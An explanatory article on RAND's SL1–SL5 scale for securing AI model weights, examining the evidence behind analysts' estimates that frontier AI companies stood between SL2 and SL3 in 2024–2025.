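# Analysts' estimates that leading AI companies protect their model weights at security level 2 to 3

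## What do the security levels SL1 to SL5 measure?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its performance, and they encode what the model can do. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop models that are at or near the most capable of their time, and they keep the weights of their best models secret. Since 2024, outside analysts have tried to estimate how well the companies protect these weights, often on a five-step scale from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). They most often place the companies between SL2 and SL3. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for RAND, an American nonprofit research organization.

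Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost, but would still need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of its layers, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

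Theft also removes the developer's safeguards, as Nevo explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer normally monitors what customers ask of a model through its API, the online interface that carries their requests, but it cannot monitor a copy running on a thief's machines. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training can remove the refusals. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives. Nevo granted that obsolescence matters for competition between countries, though a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. It matters much less if the model can help someone do something terrible, because a better model elsewhere does not make the stolen one less dangerous. A company also cannot recall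 a copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

The levels cover only the theft or copying of weights, and leave out sabotage, misuse through the ordinary API and the loss of research secrets. RAND now has a separate scale for research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out that scale and relabels the original levels "WSL", for weight security level. The AI 2027 forecast uses the same abbreviation for a stricter scale of its own.

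### Five kinds of attacker

Each security level is defined by the class of attack it is meant to withstand. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the attackers' people, time, money and prior access, and matched one security level to each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
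| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the company |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state powers such as legal cover and interception of communications |
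| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The steps between levels are uneven. OC3 attackers have a hundred times the budget of OC2 attackers and work in a team of ten rather than alone, and OC3 also includes employees with legitimate access. A company "between SL2 and SL3" could therefore fall anywhere in a very wide gap. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company at SL3 remains exposed to attacks that a leading state can routinely mount.

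RAND also published rough odds that each of 38 attack methods would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protections. Bribing or otherwise recruiting an employee has at most a 20 percent chance of success for an OC2 attacker and 60 to 80 percent for OC3. Getting an agent hired by the company has at most a 20 percent chance for OC3, 40 to 60 percent for OC4 and more than 80 percent for OC5. These odds are for a single operation, and success brings the attacker closer to the weights but may leave other defenses in the way. If many attackers of the same class try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher.

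The levels are defined more loosely than the table may suggest. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND gives no percentage for "likely". The definitions of SL2 and SL4 cover only "most" of the relevant operations. For SL5, RAND describes only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

### Outcomes and benchmarks

The levels are defined by which attackers would probably fail. RAND also gave each level a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that it estimated to be the minimum for meeting the level's goal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise separates the security thresholds from the benchmarks for reaching them.

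Expert judgment links each level's list of defenses to the attackers it is meant to stop. RAND generally placed a defense in the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks, then adjusted the lists in consultation with specialists. A company might stop OC3 attackers with measures that differ from the list, which RAND expressly allowed for. A company might also implement every listed measure and still be breached by an attacker who finds a gap that RAND did not foresee.

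Over time, a company's benchmark level becomes an even less reliable guide to its outcome level. RAND's odds reflect what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND expected the benchmarks to need correction. Nevo has since warned that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If a lone hacker with a capable model can do what once took ten professionals, a company that changes nothing will no longer meet its outcome level, even though it still meets the benchmarks.

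On either reading, a level is a minimum across all of a company's defenses. The levels are cumulative, so the SL3 benchmark includes everything in SL1 and SL2. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. RAND gave the example that heavy investment against malicious code does not compensate for a gap in physical security or in the handling of bribery, because each can be an independent path to the weights. RAND also considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model, including training, research and the public API. A poorly guarded research copy undoes the protection of a well-guarded commercial one. Strictly speaking, a level belongs to a system that holds weights, so when an analyst gives one level to a whole company, the sensible meaning is the level of its least protected copy of the weights that matter.

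### What separates SL2, SL3 and SL4

SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied without gaps. Under RAND's benchmark, the company encrypts the weights and keeps them only on servers, never on laptops. Staff need a hardware security key for any sensitive access, and the system logs what they do. An accredited outside firm tests the defenses. But the whole relevant development team may have access, and researchers may still copy the weights between internal servers if the same protections cover the copy. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

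At SL3 the defender has to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, whether as an employee, through a stolen account or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Most of the new measures follow from that assumption, above all the rule that even authorized staff may not simply read the weights. RAND offered three ways to let people work under this rule:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns text. Certification takes care. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an employee can run it over and over until the whole model is out.
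- Staff run any code they like in an environment that throttles what comes out. In one of RAND's examples a researcher may extract one gigabyte a month. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take more than 80 years to steal. RAND advised companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which still leaves more than eight years.
- Staff work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

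RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access. At most 100 people may have throttled access, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may be able to copy the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

The SL3 benchmark also includes an insider threat program, with background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. An elite outside team simulates attacks using the system's design, its code and employee credentials. The company also maintains two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. In a test, the failure of either layer counts as a failure of the whole system.

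These measures get in the way of research. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give full access to the weights and so satisfy none of the three options. Moving from SL2 to SL3 therefore requires a company's researchers to change how they work, not just a larger security budget.

SL4 adds intelligence services to the attackers a company must defend against. At critical points, the company relies on physical hardware instead of software. Hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth caps the total data that can leave the protected system, for example at 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. This cap covers every connection, whereas a comparable cap at SL3 covers only one of the permitted ways of working. The company also uses confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted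 except inside a sealed area that runs only code approved in advance. It has four independent layers of security instead of two, and a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level attackers.

Part of this depended on technology that was immature when RAND wrote. RAND wanted the sealed area to withstand physical attack, which the confidential computing then available on AI chips did not. In March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) reported that commercial chip makers still excluded physical attacks from their threat models.

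RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent security layers and, except in production use, networks with no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues, who write for a cross-industry task force, want leading companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Experts agree less about the benchmarks for the higher levels. RAND found broad agreement on SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some experts wanted a somewhat higher bar, some wanted a somewhat lower one, and some wanted a few measures added or removed. On SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures suffice against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low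 tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

### One company, two levels

That dispute is enough to give one company two different levels. A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has an insider threat program, rigorous outside testers, two independent layers of security around its commercial service, and nearly everything else in the SL3 benchmark. It also has an old research cluster where 300 employees can copy the full weights without approval.

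One analyst rates Larkfield SL3 because it has almost every measure in the benchmark in place. The analyst knows about the 300 employees but considers the limit of 20 the most debatable number on the list. Because Larkfield screens its staff and monitors the cluster, the analyst thinks an employee who tried to take the weights would probably be caught.

A second analyst starts from the outcome and rates Larkfield SL2. SL3 means that the system can likely stop an insider, but at Larkfield any one of 300 insiders can reach the weights. Nevo did a similar calculation for Rodriguez and Harris, showing that if a chief executive is 98 percent sure of each of 50 people, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 37 percent. The second analyst makes a much more generous assumption for Larkfield, 99.9 percent confidence in each person. The chance of at least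 one leak is then about 2 percent for 20 people and about 26 percent for 300. A criminal group that takes over one of those 300 accounts would also gain permission to copy the weights.

The calculation proves less than it seems to, because its percentages are illustrative and it assumes that employees act independently and that nothing stops one who has decided to steal. The first analyst would reply that the monitoring is meant to stop such a person. The two analysts therefore disagree about how well the monitoring works, which neither can determine from a list of security measures.

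Read literally, the benchmarks support the second analyst, because the levels are cumulative and Larkfield lacks a measure that RAND called critical. But RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected security teams to adapt them. A third analyst might report that Larkfield is "between SL2 and SL3", which would be more informative than either level alone, because the company is probably safe from most outside criminals but probably not from its own staff. RAND put both kinds of attacker into OC3 because a robust defense against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap, so a company can easily have one defense without the other.

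RAND called deciding which real systems meet a level "a challenging and even controversial task" because circumstances differ, experts disagree and the field keeps changing. It offered the benchmarks only to show whether an organization consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level or reaches the same goal by another route. That check is hard for a security team that can inspect its own systems, and harder for outside analysts, who usually don't know how many people can copy the weights.

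## What did RAND's 2024 report say about where AI companies stood?

RAND's 2024 report does not give a security level to any frontier AI company, or to the frontier companies as a group. RAND was better placed than most outside analysts to find out how well these companies protect their weights, because more than half of the experts it interviewed worked or had worked at frontier AI companies.

The report links a security level to a type of company only once, in an exercise where experts rated attack methods. RAND told the experts to assume the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protections, so that they would all answer the same question. The victim was hypothetical, and RAND did not apply the assumption to OpenAI, Google or any other frontier developer, so it was not a finding that the AI industry was at SL1.

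Journalists who covered the research didn't report where any company stood on the scale either. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* discussed the interim version that RAND published in 2023. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* drew on an interview about the final version with Nevo and a co-author, Dan Lahav. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, placed companies on the scale in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, before RAND published its final report.

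### How RAND gathered its evidence

RAND relied mainly on interviews with experts from six backgrounds.

| Background | Number interviewed |
|---|---|
| Senior security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who used to work at frontier organizations | 4 |
| Government specialists in information security | 6 |
| Prominent figures in the security industry | 6 |
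| Specialists in insider threats | 2 |

These add up to 32, the total in RAND's methods chapter, although the report's conclusion gives 31 without explaining the difference. Eighteen of the 32 had direct experience with a frontier company. RAND thanked some of the experts by name, including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, while others chose to remain anonymous. RAND also warned that not every expert supported every conclusion.

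These people knew a good deal about the defenses at real companies, but the questions RAND published from its initial interviews are mainly about which attacks companies should address, which defenses deserve priority, what those defenses cost, and who else to talk to. The published list has no question about which measures the interviewee's own company had in place or how the interviewee would rate it. The closest question is whether any important attacks are "underappreciated or not sufficiently secured against". The interviews were informal and RAND followed up on the answers, so some interviewees may well have described their employers' weaknesses, but RAND did not publish any such descriptions company by company.

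After the interviews, RAND sent drafts to the experts for correction and held workshops where they could debate in person how feasible each attack was. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 attack methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. The published scores are therefore what RAND called a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of expert opinion, rather than mathematical averages. RAND set aside opinions that documented attacks contradicted.

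RAND also searched academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and news stories for real cases of each attack method. It kept a method with no public example only if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts said there had been cases that were not public.

All this is reasonable evidence about what attackers can do and which defenses experts consider necessary, but much weaker evidence about the state of any company's security. RAND did not inspect any company's systems, test its defenses or count the employees who could reach its weights. It accepted that companies have a lot of security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. Fourteen of the interviewees worked for companies that people would later judge by the benchmarks, so they had a stake in how demanding the benchmarks were. This could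 have biased their answers in either direction, since a security chief may want an easy standard to meet or a demanding one to justify a larger budget.

### What RAND wrote about the companies

RAND came closest to assessing frontier companies' security in the summary that opens its 2024 report, where it listed eight measures the companies should treat as urgent. It called these measures critical to the security of model weights and said that frontier companies had "not yet comprehensively implemented" them. It judged most of them feasible within about a year for a company that prioritized them.

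RAND wrote that the companies had "not yet comprehensively" implemented the eight measures. A company could fit that description even if it had hardened some of the routes to its weights or ran an insider threat program for some of its staff. RAND considered most of the measures, but not all, feasible within a year, and it singled out confidential computing as harder than the rest.

RAND also reported, more favorably, that many of its experts understood that many organizations already had many of the report's security mechanisms in place, especially those at the lower levels. This is some reason to think that the frontier companies were not starting from nothing. However, RAND was describing organizations in general as well as frontier developers, and it did not name any company or identify a level that any company had completed.

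RAND was firmest about SL5, the top level, which it judged "currently not possible" for any company because no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. By that judgment, no company could be above SL4 in 2024. RAND estimated that the missing defenses might take around five years to develop and deploy, and doubted that this would happen without pressure from outside the companies.

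Many companies may not have been aiming for SL4 either. RAND found eight attack methods that are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, and suggested that these "may not be on the radar of many companies", since a company needs defenses against them only if it expects a state to attack. RAND was guessing at what companies were planning for and offered no evidence from particular companies.

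In 2024, the companies' published policies gave little indication of their security levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, called for stronger security for more dangerous models. According to RAND, such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, so a company could have followed its policy and been at almost any level.

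RAND's long appendix of attacks names some companies as victims. Lapsus$, a hacking group that included teenagers, got into sensitive information at Microsoft and Nvidia by deceiving employees and hijacking phone numbers. Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including passwords and keys. Researchers extracted one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, using only ordinary API access. RAND included these cases to show that the attack methods work. They are poor evidence of a company's security level because none involved the theft of a frontier model's full weights, and the company may have fixed the weakness afterwards.

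Nevo was more critical in interviews, though of the industry's direction rather than its current security. In 2023 he told VentureBeat that companies were "not on track to protecting these weights sufficiently" against the attackers who would want them in a few years. He was not worried about the models of the time, and he praised the people working on the problem. His judgment is compatible with several security levels, because a company could be at SL3 and still be badly off track if those attackers are intelligence services.

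### What the eight urgent measures imply

A reader can assign a security level to each of RAND's eight urgent measures by finding the level at which it first appears in the benchmarks. RAND did not assign these levels itself.

| Urgent measure | Where it first appears | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Write a security plan that covers all the ways of stealing weights | No matching item | None |
| Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems | RAND's commentary on SL2, but the detailed list for SL3 | SL2 or SL3 |
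| Reduce the number of people with access | Limits of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access | SL3 |
| Harden the interfaces to the weights | The rule that even authorized staff may not simply read them | SL3 |
| Run an insider threat program | Background checks, repeated screening and reporting of suspicious behavior | SL3 |
| Build defense in depth | Two independent security layers | SL3 |
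| Hire advanced outside testers who imitate real attackers | An elite team with access to code and employee credentials | SL3 |
| Adopt confidential computing | Protection of the weights while the chip is using them | SL4 |

Five of the eight measures belong to SL3. Two of those five have simpler versions at lower levels, since SL1 restricts access to relevant groups of employees and SL2 requires an accredited outside firm to test the system. But in its summary, RAND calls for fewer people with access and for advanced testing, which match the SL3 versions.

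Centralized storage is harder to assign to a level because RAND was inconsistent about it. In its commentary on SL2, RAND calls centralizing the copies "a critical component", but its detailed SL2 benchmark allows untracked copies on the internal network as long as the same protections cover them. Only the SL3 benchmark requires a small number of centrally managed locations. If centralized storage belongs to SL2, a company without it has not fully reached SL2.

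The levels are cumulative, so a company that lacks any of the five SL3 measures does not meet the SL3 benchmark. If RAND's statement holds for a company, and the measures it lacked include at least one of those five, the company was below SL3 in 2024.

A list of missing measures does not show which measures a company has, so the lower end of the range needs a separate argument. The experts' remark about the lower levels supports it a little, and RAND's choice of priorities may support it more. RAND generally advised organizations to get the controls at one level working well before investing in the next. If it followed its own advice when it chose the urgent measures, a list made up mostly of SL3 measures suggests that companies had most of SL2 in place. This argument is weaker because the list also includes confidential computing, which belongs to SL4. RAND also made an exception for organizations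 that must climb several levels within a few years, advising them to start early on measures that take a long time. The frontier companies could easily have been in that position.

RAND's evidence most naturally suggests that a typical frontier company in 2024 had most or all of the SL2 security measures and some of the SL3 ones, though RAND did not draw this conclusion itself. An analyst could fairly describe such a company as "between SL2 and SL3", or simply as SL2.

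The weakest point is the step from the companies as a group to any one of them, because RAND's summary can't support a claim about Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind in particular. RAND's statement would be true if every company lacked every measure, but also if one had everything except confidential computing and another had almost nothing. In that second case, the first company could fully meet the SL3 benchmark while the other was at SL1. RAND may have avoided separating the companies to protect its sources, or because it didn't know enough to do so.

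The inference also concerns benchmarks, and a company's real resistance to attack could be higher or lower. The software that AI developers share is one reason to suspect it was lower. In Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described machine learning infrastructure as "shockingly insecure" and thought the field was still well short of ordinary software practice, which he did not rate highly either. The built-in software of AI chips is usually not audited, common training tools rely on huge amounts of outside code, and the documentation for some of them warns against using them where security matters.

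RAND gave the example of Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use. Attackers had exploited flaws in Ray to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power. If the tools that handle the weights fall short of ordinary security practice, a company might take every measure on the SL2 list and still lose its weights to a capable lone hacker. A company can reduce this danger by isolating the machines that run such tools, but outsiders rarely know how well it has done so.

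Some of what the experts knew about the companies was also probably a year old when RAND published the final report in mid-2024, because it built on an interim report from 2023. RAND thought that most of the urgent measures would take about a year to put in place. A company that acted on the advice at once could have had them by mid-2025, after which the 2024 summary would have been a poor guide to its security.

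### Two details from the companies

A public statement from OpenAI offers a limited check on this range. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, no third-party service may have access to the weights. A strict reading of that rule would exclude OpenAI's arrangement, but RAND also lets a company at SL3 store its weights with a cloud provider, on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other organization uses. Whether OpenAI met the condition therefore depends on what Microsoft could do with the weights it held, which OpenAI did not specify in its statement.

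The size of Anthropic's security team is clearer evidence about SL4. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees at the time, and VentureBeat described Clinton as running "a small team" responsible for everything from data to physical security. RAND's benchmark for SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. For a company of 300, that means 24 people, or 8 percent of the staff, which a small team might or might not have met. SL4 requires about 100 people, a third of the company, which is too many to describe as a small team.

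Anthropic was almost certainly below the SL4 benchmark in late 2023, even though Clinton was spending nearly half of his time protecting the file that holds the weights. Analysts can't infer much about a company's security level from its leaders' strong commitment to security.

### Nevo's fifty employees

The number of people with access is the urgent measure that is easiest to put into figures. Nevo's example in Rodriguez and Harris, in which a chief executive has 98 percent confidence in each of 50 employees with full access, implies a chance of almost 64 percent that at least one of them leaks the weights. (The exact chance of no leak is just over 36 percent, slightly below the 37 that Nevo gave.)

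Nevo considered even 98 percent too generous. He argued that no chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence, because the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and someone may bribe the employees, extort them or appeal to their beliefs. RAND explained that such appeals can work on loyal people because a recruiter does not have to admit to working for a foreign government. An employee who thinks that AI is advancing too fast may hand over the weights to help someone who claims to have a plan for slowing it down.

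Employees probably don't act independently. The same recruiter may approach many of them, and the same political argument may persuade several. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a foreign service mounts a serious recruitment campaign against the company. During a campaign each employee has a 20 percent chance of giving in, and without one nobody leaks anything. Each employee is still 98 percent trustworthy overall, since 10 percent of 20 percent is 2 percent. But the chance of a leak is about 10 percent, rather than the 64 percent it would be if employees acted independently, because leaks happen only during a campaign.

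This makes Nevo's figure look far too high, but it barely helps a company that wants to reach SL3. If the campaign happens, the chance that all 50 employees hold out is 0.8 to the power of 50, or about one in 70,000. RAND defined the levels by whether a system can stop an attacker who tries, not by how likely someone is to try. By that standard, 50 people with unrestricted access are a serious weakness whether or not their decisions are independent.

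Nevo chose the number fifty for the example, and it is not a count from any company. The calculation applies only to people who can read the full weights, not to everyone who works with a model. RAND noted that a company can avoid much of the conflict between security and productivity by giving its researchers more restricted interfaces. Hundreds of employees might then use a model every day while only a handful could copy it.

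Even RAND's own SL3 limit of 20 people who can copy the weights looks high by Nevo's arithmetic. If each person has a 2 percent chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is willing is about 33 percent. The benchmark therefore cannot rely on the limit alone, and it also requires several people to approve each copy. If a theft needs two willing people, the chance that the group includes them falls to about 6 percent. An outsider who knew only that 20 people at a company can copy its weights could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

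## Who placed the companies between SL2 and SL3, and on what grounds?

Apart from the AI 2027 forecast, the two clearest estimates from 2024 and early 2025 are Jeffrey Ladish's, from February 2024, and Lisa Thiergart's, from May 2025. Both know people who work on security at the companies, and Ladish once did that work himself. Each gave the estimate in a few sentences of a conference talk, without assessing individual companies to support it.

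### Ladish's informed guess

Ladish's "informed guess" was that "most labs are somewhere between Security Level 2 and Security Level 3". He directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do in areas such as hacking and deception. He gave the estimate in a talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and published the text about five months later as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

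He said this meant the companies were "fairly secured" against most opportunistic attackers and "not fully secured" against well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. He said they were not secure against moderately resourced attacks by states, and "definitely not" against a top state that made them a high priority.

Ladish was most certain that no company could yet protect its weights at the top of the scale, and RAND thought so too. He was less sure about SL3, and thought that resistance to well-resourced criminals might vary "quite a bit" between companies. His guess was also about most companies, not all of them, so a company could have already reached SL3 or not yet reached SL2 without contradicting it.

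When Ladish spoke, RAND had published only a ten-page interim version of its report. He described SL3 as protection against somewhat well-resourced attackers who are not states, and gave the hacking group Lapsus$ as an example. In RAND's final version, SL3 also requires stopping an employee who tries to steal the weights. Ladish did not mention employees when he explained the level or placed the companies on the scale, so a company could meet his description of SL3 but not RAND's.

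Ladish did not explain how he arrived at the range. His direct experience was already two years old. In 2022 he and a colleague, Ben Mann, were the only members of Anthropic's security team, both part time. Ladish left the company that year. By early 2024, he said, the team had grown to a few dozen people and would soon double, though he knew this only as an outsider. A few dozen people was probably enough to meet RAND's SL3 staffing benchmark, but even a team twice that size would probably have fallen short of SL4's. In a note added at publication, Ladish warned that his remarks about Anthropic left out recent developments in security policy.

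Ladish had also talked with RAND's authors, particularly Nevo and Lahav. He told the audience that these conversations had influenced him a lot but that he was not speaking for RAND. Since RAND interviewed 14 people who worked at frontier companies, Ladish may have heard impressions that RAND never published. But the conversations may have covered only attacks and defenses in general.

Most of the evidence in the talk is about organizations other than AI companies. Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors, and took 22 million personnel records from the US government. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking software to governments, found a way to take over an iPhone with a message that the owner never had to open. These cases are a good reason to think that AI companies were below SL4, because defenders with more at stake had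 lost to attackers of that class. But they don't help determine whether the companies were at SL1, SL2 or SL3.

The Lapsus$ break-ins at Nvidia and Microsoft are more useful for choosing between SL2 and SL3. According to Ladish, the group took the usernames and passwords of 71,000 Nvidia employees without using any previously unknown software flaws, and it also broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies. If a group like this could do so much damage to established technology firms, a young AI company would have needed unusually good defenses to be solidly at SL3.

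Ladish thought the absence of any publicly known theft of a leading company's best model was weak evidence of good security, because he believed victims never detect most attacks by states. He pointed out that most of the targets on leaked lists from the US National Security Agency have never become known in any other way. In an April 2024 interview, AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, he similarly said that a company that sees no sign of state hackers may be unable to detect them, or may not have been attacked yet. In the talk, he also said he expected that states had already stolen model weights, though he offered no evidence of a particular theft. Such a theft would be compatible with SL3, which isn't meant to stop states.

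### Why he expected companies to stay there

Ladish argued more fully for his prediction of the security level at which companies would stop than for his estimate of their current level. He told AXRP that the necessary security controls make it very hard to get work done. He compared AI companies to startups, which sensibly neglect security because they are more likely to fail from lack of demand than from being hacked. A flaw at OpenAI had let some users see the titles of other people's chats, which was embarrassing but, in Ladish's view, did not hurt the company's income. He thought OpenAI would survive even the theft of GPT-4's weights, because it would still have its engineers and would train the next model.

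In the talk he concluded that companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said this figure was not well calibrated. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that did not.

This argument makes the range from SL2 to SL3 plausible, since a company that bought only the security that paid for itself would end up roughly there. But a company's incentives don't establish which level it had reached by February 2024. It might have been slow to buy even the security that was in its interest, or it might have bought more because its leaders were unusually cautious.

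Ladish also told AXRP that source code is probably more important than weights, because a thief who has it can train a more powerful model. Source code is also harder to protect, since the files are much smaller and far more employees need to use them. A company between SL2 and SL3 for its weights could therefore easily be worse at protecting its training methods.

### Thiergart's estimate

Fifteen months after Ladish's talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, gave a somewhat more optimistic estimate for the leading companies. Thiergart first warned that the companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". She estimated that most frontier companies were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". She added that a few very advanced ones might be starting on some of SL4, and that some others seemed to be at a much lower level. She did not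 name any of the companies.

Ladish had described which attackers the companies could stop. Thiergart's wording better fits lists of security measures, which a company can finish or start. A company still finishing the SL2 measures has not quite met the SL2 benchmark, and adopting a few SL4 measures does not put a company above SL3. "Getting solidly to SL3" could mean that a company has reached SL3 or is still on its way. Taken strictly, her estimate for most companies ranges from just under SL2 to solidly at SL3.

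Thiergart said in her talk that companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected them to move the weights into data centers. This favors the lower end of the range, because RAND's SL2 benchmark does not allow weights on laptops. A company that kept its best model on a laptop would not have met that benchmark, however good its other defenses were. Thiergart did not say how many companies did this or whether the models were their most capable ones.

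Her estimate carries some weight because she has access to the companies. She and Philip Reiner, who heads the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, lead the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that later published the SL5 standard. The task force had about 40 members at the time of her talk. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from Reiner's institute, gives a later count of more than 50 and lists decision-makers at AI companies among them, along with data center operators, chip suppliers and security researchers.

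Thiergart was in regular contact with people who run security at AI companies and know which measures are in place. But the task force was designing future defenses, and she did not claim to have audited any company's current ones. Elsewhere in the talk, she gave figures for the nationality of companies' technical staff and called them informal numbers from her own assessment after "engaging with these companies". She may have estimated the security levels in the same way, although she did not say so.

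She described only one security failure at an AI developer. An engineer at Google, which she said most people regard as one of the leaders in security, had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. This shows that an insider could get valuable secrets out of a company with a strong reputation, and stopping insiders is part of SL3. However, Google may well have guarded its weights more closely than those documents.

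The top of Thiergart's estimate is higher than Ladish's because she allowed for some work on SL4. The difference could reflect real progress between early 2024 and mid-2025. It could equally be that they had different companies in mind, or that she was counting security measures while he was thinking about attackers. She also mentioned that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Such tools may have offset some of the companies' progress by making attackers stronger.

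### How the estimate changed in retelling

The staff of the EA Forum posted an automatically generated summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* as a comment on its web page. The summary's first key point is that "Most AI labs are only at Security Level 2-3". This wording presents Ladish's guess as fact and leaves out the variation between companies. It also changes the meaning slightly, because a company "somewhere between" SL2 and SL3 has not reached SL3, whereas "Level 2-3" could describe an industry in which some companies are at each level.

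Readers of the summary could also mistakenly credit the estimate to RAND. The summary's next point is that SL5 could take five years of research and development, a figure that Ladish took from RAND and said he could not judge for himself. The summary does not mention RAND or distinguish its figure from Ladish's guess, so a reader who knows that the security levels come from RAND could reasonably assume that both claims do too.

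AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) also left out a condition Nevo had set. It originally reported him as saying that any government crash program to build advanced AI would require SL5. A correction 16 days later blamed an editing error and explained that Nevo meant only a program so strategically important that it had to withstand states' top-priority operations. The error concerned the security a project would need, not the security companies had, but it shows how easily a qualified remark about the levels can become a general rule.

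In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from February 2025, Lahav and Nevo explained how the levels help officials who lack technical training. Nevo said an official could tell a company, "You are now at, for example, security level 3", and ask it to move to SL5. He was making up a conversation to show how the scale works, but without "for example", the quote could be mistaken for a verdict on the industry from the lead author of RAND's report. He did criticize companies in the talk for not doing enough about many of the weaknesses RAND had warned of, but he didn't assign them a level. He cited a newly disclosed flaw in Meta's software for running its Llama models, which let attackers run malicious code on the server that held the weights.

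### Writers who did not repeat it

Several writers on AI security in 2025 used RAND's scale without placing the companies between SL2 and SL3. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, wanted companies to reach SL4 or higher by the time an AI could replace a top researcher, but did not estimate how far they had to go. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), a post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, put the companies at least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5, based on what SL5 requires. For example, researchers rely on many outside software packages, and if a company wrote its own replacements, they would have flaws that nobody had found yet. That is a good reason to think SL5 was far off, but it would apply just as well to a company already at SL4.

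Nevo criticized the companies' published plans in his 2025 essay. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for comparably dangerous models. Google DeepMind's actual security could have been better or worse than planned, so the plan isn't evidence that the company was at SL2.

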